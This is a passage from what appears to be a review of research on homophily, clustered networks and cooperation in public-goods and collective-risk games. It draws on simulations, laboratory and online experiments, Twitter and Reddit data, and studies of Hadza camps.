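| People play in random groups, or share one good | In the linear game, cooperation spreads only if r exceeds n (the well-mixed benchmark). | Cooperators get no extra income from clustering. Change is slower, and clusters can settle in different states (Pacheco and Santos; Wisniewski and colleagues). |
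| People play mostly with similar others | Cooperators benefit from one another and compete with everyone, which is the best case for cooperation (Cooney and colleagues; Johnson and Smirnov; Kristensen and colleagues). | Clusters of cooperators form by themselves, but cooperators compete with the people they help, so the copying rule matters a great deal (Perc; Wang and Su). |

Suppose that groups in the five-player game still form at random, but that half the time players look only at people with their own strategy, from whom they learn nothing new. With r = 3, cooperators then fall from half the population to about 12% in ten units of time, instead of to under 2%. With r = 6, where a player's own contribution returns more to them than it costs, cooperators rise to 73% in the same time instead of 88%. In the linear game, clustered learning therefore slows change in either direction. Clustered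 play can reverse the direction of change, as it does at r = 3 with an index of 0.25.

Clustered learning matters more when a population can settle in more than one state, because it affects which state each cluster reaches. It can keep poor countries from copying rich ones, or shield a class that already tends to contribute from outside influence. It may also affect whether anyone starts contributing.

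### Finding the first contributors

In a large group, one person's contribution makes so little difference that nobody wants to go first. *Homophily, networks, and critical mass* (Centola, 2013) proposes that a few keen people can solve this problem by agreeing to start together, and that homophily helps them find one another.

In the model, 1,000 people can each make one contribution, which costs 1, to a good that everyone shares. People value the good differently, and in the main example their values follow a bell curve with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 200. As people contribute, the level of the good rises along an S-shaped curve from almost 0 to almost 1, so each early contribution adds more than the one before.

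By Centola's formula, the first contribution raises the level of the good by about 0.00055, which is worth the cost only to someone who values the good at more than about 1,820. Practically nobody does. The eighth contribution adds about 0.00095, which is worth the cost to anyone who values the good at more than about 1,055. About eleven people in a thousand do, enough to form a coalition of eight. A coalition of seven would fail because only three or four people value the good enough to be its seventh contributor.

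The obstacle is free-riding within the coalition. About 98% of people would rather be one of eight contributors than have nobody contribute, but nearly all of them would prefer that the other seven contributed without them. Centola assumes that a coalition acts only if every member is willing. Once eight people have contributed, further contributions become more valuable. By the sixteenth contribution, more than half of the population would gain from contributing, so mobilisation then continues largely on its own.

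To test whether the keen people could find each other, Centola placed everyone on a grid and let them form coalitions only with their 24 nearest neighbours. Centola measured homophily as the correlation between neighbours' values and varied it from zero to about 0.9. The size of the coalition needed varied from two to twelve, and each case was run 100 times.

More homophily raised the success rate for every coalition size. Without it, coalitions of four or more never formed, and even pairs had only modest success, because willing people had too few willing neighbours. If about ten people in a thousand are willing, a willing person has on average 0.25 willing neighbours but needs seven. With homophily, neighbours have similar values, so willing people live near each other.

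Centola then replaced local links with random ones while keeping linked people similar. The success rate for coalitions of eight fell from over 80% to almost zero. Two willing people might still be linked, but they no longer shared willing neighbours, so a coalition of eight rarely formed. Pairs did about as well as before because each person needed only one partner.

These results contradict earlier models, including some of Centola's own, in which moderate homophily worked best. People in those models learned of contributions only from their contacts, so an effort that began among very similar people did not spread beyond them. In the 2013 model, people keen to contribute cluster to reach an agreement, but everyone can see the level of the good and so learns of their contributions, which means the cluster is not an echo chamber in the strict sense.

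The argument also depends on how well the good holds its value as more people share it, which Centola calls jointness of supply. Jointness is 1 if extra users take nothing away from the others and 0 if the good is fully divided among them. Centola's network simulations set it at 0.3. With the same 1,000 people, the formula gives a critical mass of 36 if jointness is 0.2, about 120 if it is 0.1, and about 350 if it is zero. All three are more than anyone could recruit from 24 neighbours, however alike they are. Homophily therefore solves the start-up problem only when the critical mass is small enough to recruit from one person's neighbours.

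### Persuading everyone else

In *Guided rewiring of social networks reduces polarization and accelerates collective action*, Frei, Everall and Ringsmuth (2023) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They simulated 1,089 agents with an average of eight links each. Opinions could range from −1 (complete defection) to 1 (complete cooperation) and initially averaged −0.25.

In each step, a random agent responded to a random neighbour. The agent could then form a new link and drop an old one. Frei and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the new contact, and averaged 80 runs for each:

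- anyone at all;
- someone on the same side of the issue;
- someone on the opposite side.

For the last two rules, they also varied whether the new contact was a friend of a friend or someone outside the agent's community.

In all the main runs, including those with a fixed network, clusters with extreme opinions formed first and cooperation then gradually took over. Cooperation took over fastest when agents formed new links to opponents. Random new links also sped it up, while links to similar agents made it slower than on a fixed network. Whether the new contact was socially near or far made little difference. Links to opponents shortened the period of polarisation but did not lower its peak.

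Cooperation wins in this model because of a small outside push, which represents favourable policies, media coverage and morals. An agent's response depends on the sum of 0.6 times its own opinion, about 0.5 times its neighbour's, and the push of 0.05. When a complete defector meets a complete cooperator, this sum averages −0.05 for the defector and +0.15 for the cooperator. With the model's random variation, the defector's sum is positive about 38% of the time, while the cooperator's is negative only about 18% of the time. Meetings between opponents therefore favour cooperation, and new links between them produce more such meetings.

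The formula is symmetrical, so a push of −0.05 would favour defection by the same amount. Bridges between the camps would then speed up the spread of inaction. Frei and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to favourable social and political conditions. A cooperative outcome was also less likely when agents were very stubborn, because most leaned towards defection at the start and few changed their minds.

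Frei and colleagues argue that their findings differ from Centola's because of what people can observe. Centola's agents see the shared good respond to contributions. In Frei and colleagues' model, the resource is so large that nobody notices a response, so cooperation can spread only through personal contact. This seems right, and the two models also cover different stages. In Centola's model, willing people need to find one another before anyone acts, whereas in the other, cooperators need to win over opponents. A movement might benefit from close-knit organisers at first and from wider contacts later.

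There are reasons to be cautious about the case for bridges. Agents in the rewiring model pay no cost for cooperating and receive no benefit from a public good, so the simulations show how fast an opinion spreads without the temptation to free-ride. Frei and colleagues also assume that links between opponents last as long as other links, although they cite evidence that people who disagree tend to avoid each other. Contact can also backfire when the camps dislike each other. In the model in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman, 2025), groups polarise whenever hostility towards the other group is stronger than favouritism towards their own.

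People may be more willing to keep links to those who disagree with them when they need to reach agreement. Gradwohl, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese (2023), in *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree*, rewarded members of 244 six-person networks for settling on one colour but gave them reasons to prefer different colours. Players who controlled their own links avoided those who already agreed with them, which prevented polarised clusters from forming.

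Temporary bridges between clusters can also work. In Raoufi and colleagues' simulations of agents estimating a quantity, some agents stopped updating their own estimates for a time and carried them to other clusters. This could restore a consensus that homophily and short-range communication had prevented, provided that enough agents stayed behind to use the estimates the carriers brought.

### When contacts give the wrong impression

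In Centola's model, people willing to contribute know whom they can count on. Clustering can mislead people who instead have to guess what the rest of society will do.

*Segregation and clustering of preferences erode socially beneficial coordination* (Vasconcelos, Weber, Levin and three others, 2021) studies an action that benefits everyone if enough people take it. Everyone prefers that most people act, though some value this outcome more than others, and acting is costly when most others do not. A summary from the Institute for Advanced Study at the University of Amsterdam gives the example of an electric car, which is expensive to run for the only owner in a place without charging stations.

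The model separates three things that people call polarisation. Differences in how much people value the action did no harm by themselves and could help, because the keenest people's willingness to act gave others confidence. Segregated networks could hamper coordination, because people judged society by their close contacts. The harm was greatest when people with similar valuations were also linked to each other, because their contacts then gave them a distorted picture of society.

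As a simplified example, suppose 60 of 100 people are keen on an action that needs 70 participants, and each person joins if at least half of their ten contacts are keen. In a mixed network, people have about six keen contacts each, so everyone joins and the action succeeds. If the keen people instead have nine keen contacts each, the other 40 have only 1.5 on average, and most stay out. The 60 keen people go ahead, expecting wide support, and fall short of 70. Everyone loses, although all 100 would have gained by acting together.

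Weber and Levin also ran an online group experiment with 750 people, randomly varying how much participants valued each option and what they knew about others. They report that the results support the model's conclusion that polarisation can block an action that would benefit everyone. Because they assigned the information at random, the experiment provides stronger evidence about cause and effect than a comparison of existing communities would. But it tested a coordination problem, in which people want to act if others do. In a linear public-goods game, a self-interested player has no reason to contribute even after learning that others will.

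Theoretical work suggests that the problem is fairly general. *Dispersed Behavior and Perceptions in Assortative Societies* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii) analyses coordination among people who mostly meet others of similar wealth or political views and may therefore misjudge society as a whole. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, 2026) shows that people who can coordinate only with those near them settle on different actions in different parts of a network. The resulting loss can be made very small on some networks but not on others.

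Centola's result is compatible with this one because clustering helps when a few people can start something by themselves and everyone can see what they have done, but hurts when success needs most of the population and people have only their contacts to judge by.

### Concern that stays in one camp

People also learn from others which problems deserve their effort. In *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges*, Yoon and Yang (2026) model two equal groups and two competing issues. People learn about one issue, such as the economy, largely from experience, and about the other, such as climate change, mostly from what people around them think, tending to follow the majority.

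In the main case, both issues are equally severe, and people who relied only on experience would be concerned about each with a probability of 75%. For the socially learned issue, however, the opinions of others have a weight of 90%. At the start, 55% of one group and 45% of the other are concerned, and each group learns only from its own members. By the model's equations, concern about the socially learned issue then rises to about 97% in the first group and falls to about 8% in the second, for an average of about 53%. Concern about the other issue reaches about 85% in both groups, so society gives priority to the socially learned issue with a probability of only about 22%.

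Preventing this polarisation takes less contact than undoing it. If each group's members influence the other group 0.2 times as much as their own from the start, both groups become concerned. Once the groups have polarised, raising this influence from zero to 0.2 changes little, but raising it to 0.5 makes the unconcerned group concerned, and a majority then prioritises the issue. Modest dialogue programmes might therefore appear to fail until they pass a threshold.

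The bias reverses when problems are mild enough that experience alone would worry fewer than half of the people. Separation then keeps one group highly concerned, and people give the socially learned issue more priority than its severity warrants. An echo chamber can sustain concern as well as complacency, and whether that is useful depends on how serious the problem is.

Yoon and Yang chose their parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to data. The model resembles American opinion, in that roughly 60% of adults worry about global warming but only about 35% call it a top national priority. But that gap could have other explanations, such as immediate expenses feeling more pressing. The model also covers only concern and priority, with no cost of contributing, so it cannot show whether concerned people would contribute.

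### What measurements of online discussion establish

In *Quantifying the structure of controversial discussions with unsupervised methods*, Kolic, Aguirre-López and colleagues (2022) measured clustering in talk about the climate, using 41.8 million tweets by 8.7 million users from March to December 2019. In a typical week, the 50 most retweeted users received almost half of all retweets. Kolic and colleagues identified the audience that retweeted each leading user, and then the less prominent accounts that this audience also retweeted.

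They measured how far two such sets of accounts overlapped, as a share of all the accounts in either set. The overlap was typically about 0.23 between leading users in the same camp and 0.04 between a believer in human-caused climate change and a sceptic. In a randomised network that preserved users' average numbers of retweets, it was about 0.22. Leading users in the same camp therefore shared sources about as much as chance would predict, while those in opposite camps shared far fewer.

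The echo chambers lasted all year, although most of the users in them changed from one week to the next. A discussion can therefore stay divided even while many people join and leave it. Polarisation fell significantly around the large climate strikes of September 2019, while the number of sceptics rose.

Opinions also cluster on topics other than the climate. *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (Luan, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) examined discussions of politics on Reddit and of Covid-19 and contentious political topics on Twitter. The people a user engaged with had a narrower range of opinions than in randomised networks, by about 0.6 standard deviations in the two reply networks. The clustering was stronger among the accounts that people followed, perhaps because people often reply to those they disagree with.

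Such clusters can affect what people believe. Linköping University's *Online echo chambers structurally favor the spreading of misinformation* compared politically segregated networks with evenly mixed ones in an experiment with American participants, and found that segregation favoured false messages. But sharing a message requires almost no sacrifice, and neither the experiment nor the Twitter data recorded contributions to a public good, so they don't show whether people in an echo chamber contribute less than they would in a mixed group.

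## What experiments and field studies show about clustered groups

In experiments, participants decide how much of their own money to give, so researchers can measure contributions directly, which they cannot do with data from online discussions. Researchers can also decide who is grouped with whom, which makes it easier to tell what clustering causes.

### Sorting people by how much they give

In *Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success*, Junikka, Molleman and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of grouping generous people together. Their 240 participants played in sessions of sixteen, in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 points and chose how many to put into their group's pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally among the four members.

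For the first ten rounds, the groups changed at random, and the researchers recorded how much each person gave. The groups then stayed fixed for 15 rounds. In a third of the sessions, the fixed groups were random. In the rest, the four most generous people formed one group, the next four another, and so on. In half of the sorted sessions, the researchers told participants how the sorting worked and where they ranked.

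Suppose half of the people always give 20 points and the rest give nothing. In groups with two of each, contributors finish a round with 20 points and the others with 40. In sorted groups, contributors finish with 40 and the others with 20. The average is 30 either way, because sorting in a linear game can raise total earnings only if it changes how much people give.

In the experiment, average contributions were about the same in sorted and random groups, but sorting spread contributions further apart. When sorted, the most generous people tended to give more than similar people in random groups, and the least generous gave less. The difference was largest among the least generous.

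Generous people gained from the sorting. In the sorted sessions, people who gave one point more on average in the first stage earned about 1.8 points more on average in the second. In the random sessions, the difference was about 0.2 points and not clearly different from zero. In theory, cooperators in groups of four with r = 2 earn more than defectors only if the index of assortativity is above 1/3, and sorting by past behaviour apparently raised it above that level.

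Knowing about the sorting made no detectable difference. In the first round after sorting, members of the most generous groups gave 17.7 of their 20 points if they knew and 15.6 if they did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Contributions then fell in every tier, including the most generous.

Two earlier experiments found more benefit from clustering. In 2005 Simon Gächter and Christian Thöni told participants that they were in groups of like-minded people. Groups of cooperators kept contributing more than even the most cooperative random groups. Groups of free-riders also contributed for a while, apparently for strategic reasons, before their cooperation collapsed. In 2007 Anna Gunnthorsdottir, Daniel Houser and Kevin McCabe regrouped people after every round by how much they had just given, without telling them. People who began as cooperators kept giving for longer than in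 random groups.

All three experiments suggest that cooperators do better among other cooperators, but it is less certain that sorting raises contributions overall. Junikka and colleagues had only 20 fixed groups in each condition, so they could have missed a moderate increase. Still, their result is a reason not to judge sorting by its best groups, since the groups left with the least generous people may lose as much as the others gain.

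### Fixed networks

Many people are conditional cooperators, who give more when others do. They might therefore do best in close-knit networks, where a person's neighbours also influence one another. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested this with networks of 24 people, each linked to the same five others for ten rounds. The networks ranged from four separate groups of six, in which everyone was linked to everyone else (a clustering coefficient of 1), to a random network (0.09).

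In 23 games across five kinds of network, contributions declined in much the same way and did not differ significantly between networks in any round. But with only three to eight games for each kind of network, the experiment could have detected only fairly large effects.

In 30 further games, computer programs played four of the 24 positions. They either always gave everything or always gave nothing, and nearly every human player had exactly one of them as a neighbour. People gave more next to a full contributor and less next to a defector. Links between a program's neighbours made their contributions more alike, but not higher. This probably explains why clustering had so little effect on average, since a close-knit group can reinforce free-riding just as well as generosity.

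The influence of generous players also didn't spread far. In another 20 games, Suri and Watts placed the fully contributing programs in adjacent pairs. People next to two of them gave less than people next to one, perhaps because so much generosity tempted them to free-ride. People two steps away gave slightly less than those in the same positions in games without programs.

Models of rich and poor countries have led to a proposal to add a few players who always contribute. In those models, their example spreads from one player to the next. In the first set of games with programs, full contributors raised other people's giving by 0.8 to 1.4 times the extra amount that the programs themselves gave, depending on the network. This increase was useful, but it came from direct contact, so such contributors would probably do the most good if they were spread widely.

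#### When fixed links did help

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had used the wrong payoffs and so found no benefit from fixed networks. In their game, each player had k neighbours on a virtual ring and had to cooperate with all of them or none. Cooperating cost 10 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour b units. Theory predicted that cooperation would last if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/10, was greater than k.

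In a laboratory experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed but declined when the experimenters reshuffled them every round. The researchers then recruited 1,163 people online and tested ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and kept falling otherwise. Clusters of cooperators formed only in the games where it levelled off, and defectors in those games no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

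This fits most of the earlier failures. According to Rand and colleagues, the effective ratio was 2.67 with five neighbours in Suri and Watts's experiment, and 5.67 with eight neighbours in Grujić, Fosco and colleagues' *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010). Two other experiments met the condition without finding stable cooperation. One ran each network only once, and participants in the other weren't told how payoffs worked.

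The comparison with reshuffled positions is imperfect because reshuffling both breaks up clusters and stops people from rewarding or punishing the same neighbours over time. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation declined even among fixed neighbours when the ratio was too low, and that the condition still predicted cooperation after they controlled for the ratio itself. This answers much of the objection. But having few neighbours makes the condition easier to meet and also makes reciprocity easier, so some of the benefit may come from reciprocity.

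#### How people's choices differ from the models' copying rules

In the models behind this condition, players rarely do anything except copy successful neighbours, but real people often switch for no visible reason. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated had no defector to copy, yet they switched to defection 14.1% of the time when the ratio was too low and 5.1% of the time when it was high enough.

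Such switches break up clusters from within, so cooperation needs a higher benefit to survive. With a switching rate of 5.1%, the required ratio rises from 2 to 3.35 for people with two neighbours, and from 4 to 4.99 for people with four. The combinations that worked in the online experiment also meet these higher ratios.

People also seem to respond more to what their neighbours do than to what those neighbours earn. Grujić and others (2014) summed up their comparison of several grid experiments as "conditional cooperation and payoff irrelevance". *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) examined the decisions of 400 people on grids that were either fixed or changed after each interaction, and found that the way people changed their strategies did not promote cooperation.

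This difference matters most at the edge of a cluster. In the grid model, a cooperator on a straight border can earn more than the defector opposite and so has a reason to keep cooperating. But a conditional cooperator there may stop because the defector is exploiting them. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015) reports this happening among people who could move around a partly empty grid. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as those at the edge stopped tolerating defectors.

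Rand and colleagues suggest a possible reason why the models' condition predicted people's behaviour so well. When the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, a cooperator comes out ahead if just one neighbour cooperates. With two neighbours and a ratio of 4, cooperating costs 20 and one cooperative neighbour provides 40. With four neighbours and a ratio of 2, cooperating costs 40 and one cooperative neighbour provides only 20. People willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose money would therefore behave roughly as the condition predicts, even if they never copied anyone.

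### Letting people choose their partners

A conditional cooperator on a fixed network can respond to a free-rider only by giving less, which also hurts generous neighbours. If people can change their links, they can drop the free-rider instead.

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when people could change their links often. It declined when the network was fixed, when it was reshuffled every round, and when people could change their links only occasionally. People tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate. Fixed links would not be expected to sustain cooperation in this experiment, because the benefit-to-cost ratio was only 2 and people had 3.25 neighbours on average. Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011),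 in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, also found more cooperation when people could break their links.

In an experiment with 2,675 participants, David Melamed and colleagues separated the effects of clustering, changeable links and reputation (*Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, 2018). According to Crane's *Want people to work together?* (2018), about 25 people played in each of the main games for 16 rounds, and each could pay 50 units to give a partner 100. Some networks began with tight clusters and others were random.

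People in clustered networks cooperated more if the links were fixed. If the links could change, the initial clustering made no difference, presumably because people could build their own clusters. Information about past behaviour affected whom people chose as partners but did not raise overall cooperation. The result for fixed networks conflicts with Suri and Watts's, but the games were different, and Suri and Watts may also have had too few groups to detect an effect.

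Melamed and colleagues also varied whether people made one decision for all their partners or a separate decision for each. When people decided separately, cooperation was as high in fixed networks as in changeable ones. They could stop helping a defector without dropping the link or hurting anyone else. A contributor to a public good cannot withhold help from one defector, because everyone in the group shares the benefit, so the ability to leave a group is likely to matter more for public goods than for favours between two people.

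Letting people change their links may not be enough to support cooperation if most of them are selfish. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, classified participants as egoistic or prosocial, meaning concerned about others' payoffs as well as their own, and then built networks of only egoists, only prosocial people, or half of each. Changeable links helped prosocial people cooperate but did not help egoists do so. This suggests that choosing partners works mainly by letting people who already want to cooperate find and keep one another.

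#### Moving effort between groups

People can also avoid free-riders without cutting ties with anyone, by putting more effort into another group when one disappoints them. Most people belong to several groups, such as a workplace, a club and a congregation, and few belong to exactly the same ones. Berman, Iannaccone and Modak (2023), in *How personalized networks can limit free riding*, studied this with a simulation and an experiment in which each person could contribute to several public goods.

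In initial results from three treatments, having several groups raised cooperation overall and reduced the damage done by free-riders. Free-riders became partly isolated as others moved their contributions to other groups, and nobody had to punish, exclude or even identify them. These effects were stronger in early sessions where the researchers added automated players to make the groups differ more. The mechanism seems realistic for voluntary associations, but it depends on people having another group to contribute to, so it offers little help with a good such as a stable climate, which no other group can replace.

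#### Who gets left out

Most of these experiments gave everyone the same resources. Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, asked what happens when some people are more valuable partners than others. Their 336 participants played in groups of eight and formed new pairs in each of 24 rounds. The researchers randomly gave each person either 75 or 25 units per round and multiplied each unit that person contributed by either 1.7 or 1.3. Each pair then split the multiplied contributions equally.

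In half the groups, a computer assigned partners so that everyone met each type equally often. In the other half, people ranked the four types and the computer followed their rankings as closely as it could. They knew a potential partner's type but not how that person had behaved.

Nearly two thirds of first choices were for the richest and most productive type. People of that type mostly chose one another, and they were paired with their own type in 73% of rounds. The poorest and least productive people were paired with their own type in 67% of rounds, although they had asked for it only 17% of the time.

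People sorted by wealth, though at first they had little preference for partners like themselves. Almost everybody wanted the same partners, and those partners wanted one another. Over time, the other types began to ask for their own type more often, perhaps because they expected the most popular partners to reject them. An observer who saw only the later rounds might conclude that people had separated because they preferred their own type, but the separation came first.

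The share of their money that people contributed declined when partners were assigned, but showed no clear decline when people chose their partners. Total earnings did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but their distribution did.

| | Assigned partners | Chosen partners |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings going to the richest, most productive quarter | 34% | 52% |
| Share going to the poorest, least productive quarter | 20% | 9% |
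| Gini index (0 means complete equality) | 0.24 | 0.44 |

If everyone contributes everything, a person of the most favoured type earns 127.5 in a round with a similar partner and 80 with a partner of the least favoured type. The least favoured person also earns 80 in that mixed pair, but only 32.5 with a similar partner. When the two types separate, each person of the most favoured type therefore gains 47.5, the same amount that each person of the least favoured type loses.

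The experiment probably exaggerates how much people care about wealth, because participants could not choose partners by their past generosity. But *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* reports a similar pattern from an experiment in which 1,080 people could change their network connections. Participants sought richer partners and cooperated more with them to keep the connection, which increased inequality. Partner choice can therefore protect cooperation while excluding people who would cooperate if they had more to offer.

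### Groups with a shared identity

Outside the laboratory, people choosing partners often know more about others' backgrounds than about how much they contribute. Chen, Lane and McDonald (2024), in *Social Identity in Network Formation*, created artificial identities to test how they affect links and contributions. They recruited 384 people in China and divided them into 32 "societies" of twelve. In each society, people listened to pairs of pieces by Bach and joined one of two groups based on which they preferred. Group members then spent ten minutes answering questions together online.

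Over 25 rounds, participants chose neighbours and played a public-goods game with them. They could give all, two thirds, one third or none of an endowment. For most outcomes, participants earned the most with five neighbours. Both people had to agree to a new link, but either could end an existing one. Participants could see an existing neighbour's identity and last contribution, but only the identity of a potential neighbour.

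Some societies started with everyone linked to two people of their own identity, and others with everyone linked to two people of the other identity. In each round, a link had either an 80% or a 30% chance of being open to change.

| Identity of first neighbours | Chance that a link could change | Neighbours of same identity, rounds 6–25 | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 80% | 61% | 73% |
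| Same | 30% | 50% | 62% |
| Other | 80% | 49% | 75% |
| Other | 30% | 45% | 70% |

People were somewhat more likely to propose links to their own group. For example, in the societies that began segregated and had an 80% chance of change, they took 40% of the opportunities to link with their own group and 34% of the opportunities to link with the other group. Societies that began segregated also stayed more segregated than those that began mixed.

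Each person shared an identity with five others and differed from six, so if links had formed at random, about 45% of a person's neighbours would have shared their identity. Three of the four kinds of society ended up within about five percentage points of this figure. Only societies that began segregated and allowed frequent changes were clearly more divided.

Greater mobility increased segregation, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to mix the groups. When links changed easily, people were more likely to drop neighbours of the other identity, whereas when changes were rare, they were more likely to drop low contributors, perhaps because they feared being stuck with them. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the difference in how strongly people reacted to low contributions was not quite statistically significant, and chance differences in which links could change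 also added to the gap in segregation.

Neither the starting network nor mobility significantly affected contributions over the whole game, although contributions in later rounds were somewhat higher when links changed easily. Earnings did not differ significantly either. In societies that began segregated, people with more neighbours of their own identity contributed more. But the researchers did not randomly assign the neighbours people had later in the game, so this doesn't show that similar neighbours made people more generous.

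In *Homophily and segregation in cooperative networks*, Melamed, Munn and colleagues (2020) combined a large online experiment with a simulation. They found that homophily promoted cooperation even after they accounted for the other main causes of cooperation. It also led people to choose new partners similar to themselves, which increased clustering within groups and segregation between them. Homophily may therefore help people cooperate within their own group while leaving fewer links through which groups could cooperate with each other.

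Real identities might matter more than artificial ones because they have a history. *Differences in Cooperation and Reputation Formation in Heterogeneous and Homogeneous Groups* reports three studies in which a total of 875 people played public-goods games in groups that were mixed or uniform by gender, race or age. The mix did not significantly change how people judged one another's reputations. It had some effect on reciprocity, mostly by changing how lenient people were towards those who did not cooperate. Race was an exception, since White participants cooperated more with cooperative White partners than with cooperative Black partners.

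These studies give little support to the idea that mixed groups are generally worse at providing public goods. They also suggest that different kinds of similarity can have different effects. A person's race can affect how others treat them even when they have shown that they cooperate, whereas Chen and colleagues' musical groups had less effect on new links as the game went on.

### Cooperation in Hadza camps

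The Hadza of Tanzania are hunter-gatherers who live in small camps and often move between them. Researchers study them partly because their way of life may resemble the conditions in which human cooperation evolved. In *Social networks and cooperation in hunter-gatherers* (2012), Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues mapped the social ties of 205 adults in 17 camps and had them play a public-goods game. Participants received sticks of honey and decided how many to donate. The researchers tripled the donations and divided them among the participants in that camp.

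Among the Hadza, donations varied much more between camps than within them. Generous people therefore tended to live with other generous people, which corresponds to a positive index of assortativity. People with social ties to each other were also similar in several respects, including how much they gave. According to models, this kind of clustering could help cooperation evolve, and the Hadza show it without modern institutions.

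Several processes could have produced this pattern. Generous people may have chosen to live together, or people may have adopted the habits of their camp. Members of a camp may also have shared circumstances that made them all more or less generous, such as a recent run of good or bad hunting. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* explains that statistical controls cannot fully separate these causes, because people may choose one another for traits that researchers have not measured, and the resulting similarity then looks like influence.

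Following people over time can narrow down the possible explanations for clustering. *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change and Mixing* (Smith et al., 2018) used data from several visits to the Hadza between 2010 and 2016. Camps differed in how much their members gave in every year of the study, even though many people had moved. Individuals were not consistently generous or selfish, and people who gave similar amounts were not noticeably more likely to live together later. The best predictor of a person's donation was how much their current campmates gave.

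This makes it less likely that the clusters come from generous people seeking one another out, and more likely that people adjust to the camp they are in. But shared circumstances could still explain part of the similarity, because nobody assigned the Hadza to camps at random. Even if campmates influence one another, they could spread low giving as easily as high giving, as Suri and Watts's players did.

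## Do clustered groups avert shared losses better than mixed ones?

The models of rich and poor countries give conflicting results on whether separation helps people prevent a shared loss. Manfred Milinski and colleagues first tested this kind of problem in an experiment with real money in 2008, and many researchers have since varied their design.

### The original experiment

Six players each started with €40. In each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, and the group's target was €120. If the group reached it, everyone kept what they had not contributed, and the €120 paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group fell short, its members lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

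If everyone gives €20, everyone keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, players keep an average of €36 when the risk of loss is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. At 90%, the group gains a lot by reaching the target, but *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that only about half of the groups did. The successful groups fell behind at first and caught up in the last rounds.

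Waiting is dangerous because six players can add at most €24 a round. A group with €40 after seven rounds can no longer succeed, even if everyone gives the maximum in every remaining round.

### Groups with rich and poor members

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added inequality to the game and set the risk at 50%. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In equal groups, it contributed €2 per round for each player. In unequal groups, it contributed €4 per round for three players and nothing for the other three, so the three poor players had €28 each and the three rich players had €40 each when they began to make their own choices.

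Five of ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of ten unequal groups. When players could make nonbinding announcements of how much they planned to give, seven equal groups and six unequal ones succeeded.

These numbers are small. If inequality had no effect, a gap at least as large as five to two would arise by chance about 35% of the time. Researchers would need nearly 40 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

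Later experiments did not settle the question. *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (Waichman, Requate and colleagues, 2019) summarises two of them, by Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2013) and by Brown and Kroll (2017). In the Barcelona experiment reported in *Resource heterogeneity*, the risk of loss was 90%, and players in unequal groups started with between €20 and €60.

| Experiment | Equal groups that succeeded | Unequal groups that succeeded |
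|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues, no announcements | 50% | 20% |
| Tavoni and colleagues, with announcements | 70% | 60% |
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | 87% | 62% |
| Brown and Kroll, fixed risk | 60% | 70% |
| Brown and Kroll, risk that depends on contributions | 25% | 55% |
| Barcelona experiment | 100% | 100% |

Every group in Barcelona succeeded, so that experiment cannot show whether inequality affects success. Only about half of Milinski and colleagues' groups succeeded at the same risk, which shows that the same game can produce very different results with different people.

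Waichman and colleagues also varied how much people stood to lose. Groups that missed the target faced a two-thirds risk of a loss. In some groups, everyone would lose 75% of their remaining money. In others, three members would lose 90% and three 60%. The groups with unequal losses succeeded significantly more often. Unequal wealth made no significant difference, whether or not the poor also faced the larger losses.

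### Who paid

In the unequal groups that succeeded in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, rich and poor players each contributed about €20 over the game. The computer had already taken €12 of that from each poor player, so the poor chose to give about €8 more. In the groups that failed, the rich gave about €13 and the poor chose to give about €6.

Rich players in successful groups also gave more in the first round they controlled, an average of €3.17 versus €2.06 in failing groups. Tavoni and colleagues see this as an early signal of willingness to share the burden. The signal may have encouraged others, but groups with more generous rich members would have been more likely to succeed anyway.

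In two other experiments, the poor gave a larger share of their money than the rich did. In Barcelona, the poorest players gave about 71% of their money and the richest about 47%. Among the richest, those who firmly agreed that contributions should be proportional to wealth gave €2.60 a round, compared with €3.05 for those who did not.

Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, studied 60 groups, each with two richer players (£20) and two poorer players (£10). The target was £30 and the risk was 50%. The poor gave 62% of their money and the rich 48%. Successful groups differed from failing ones mainly in how much the poor gave (68% of their money versus 40%).

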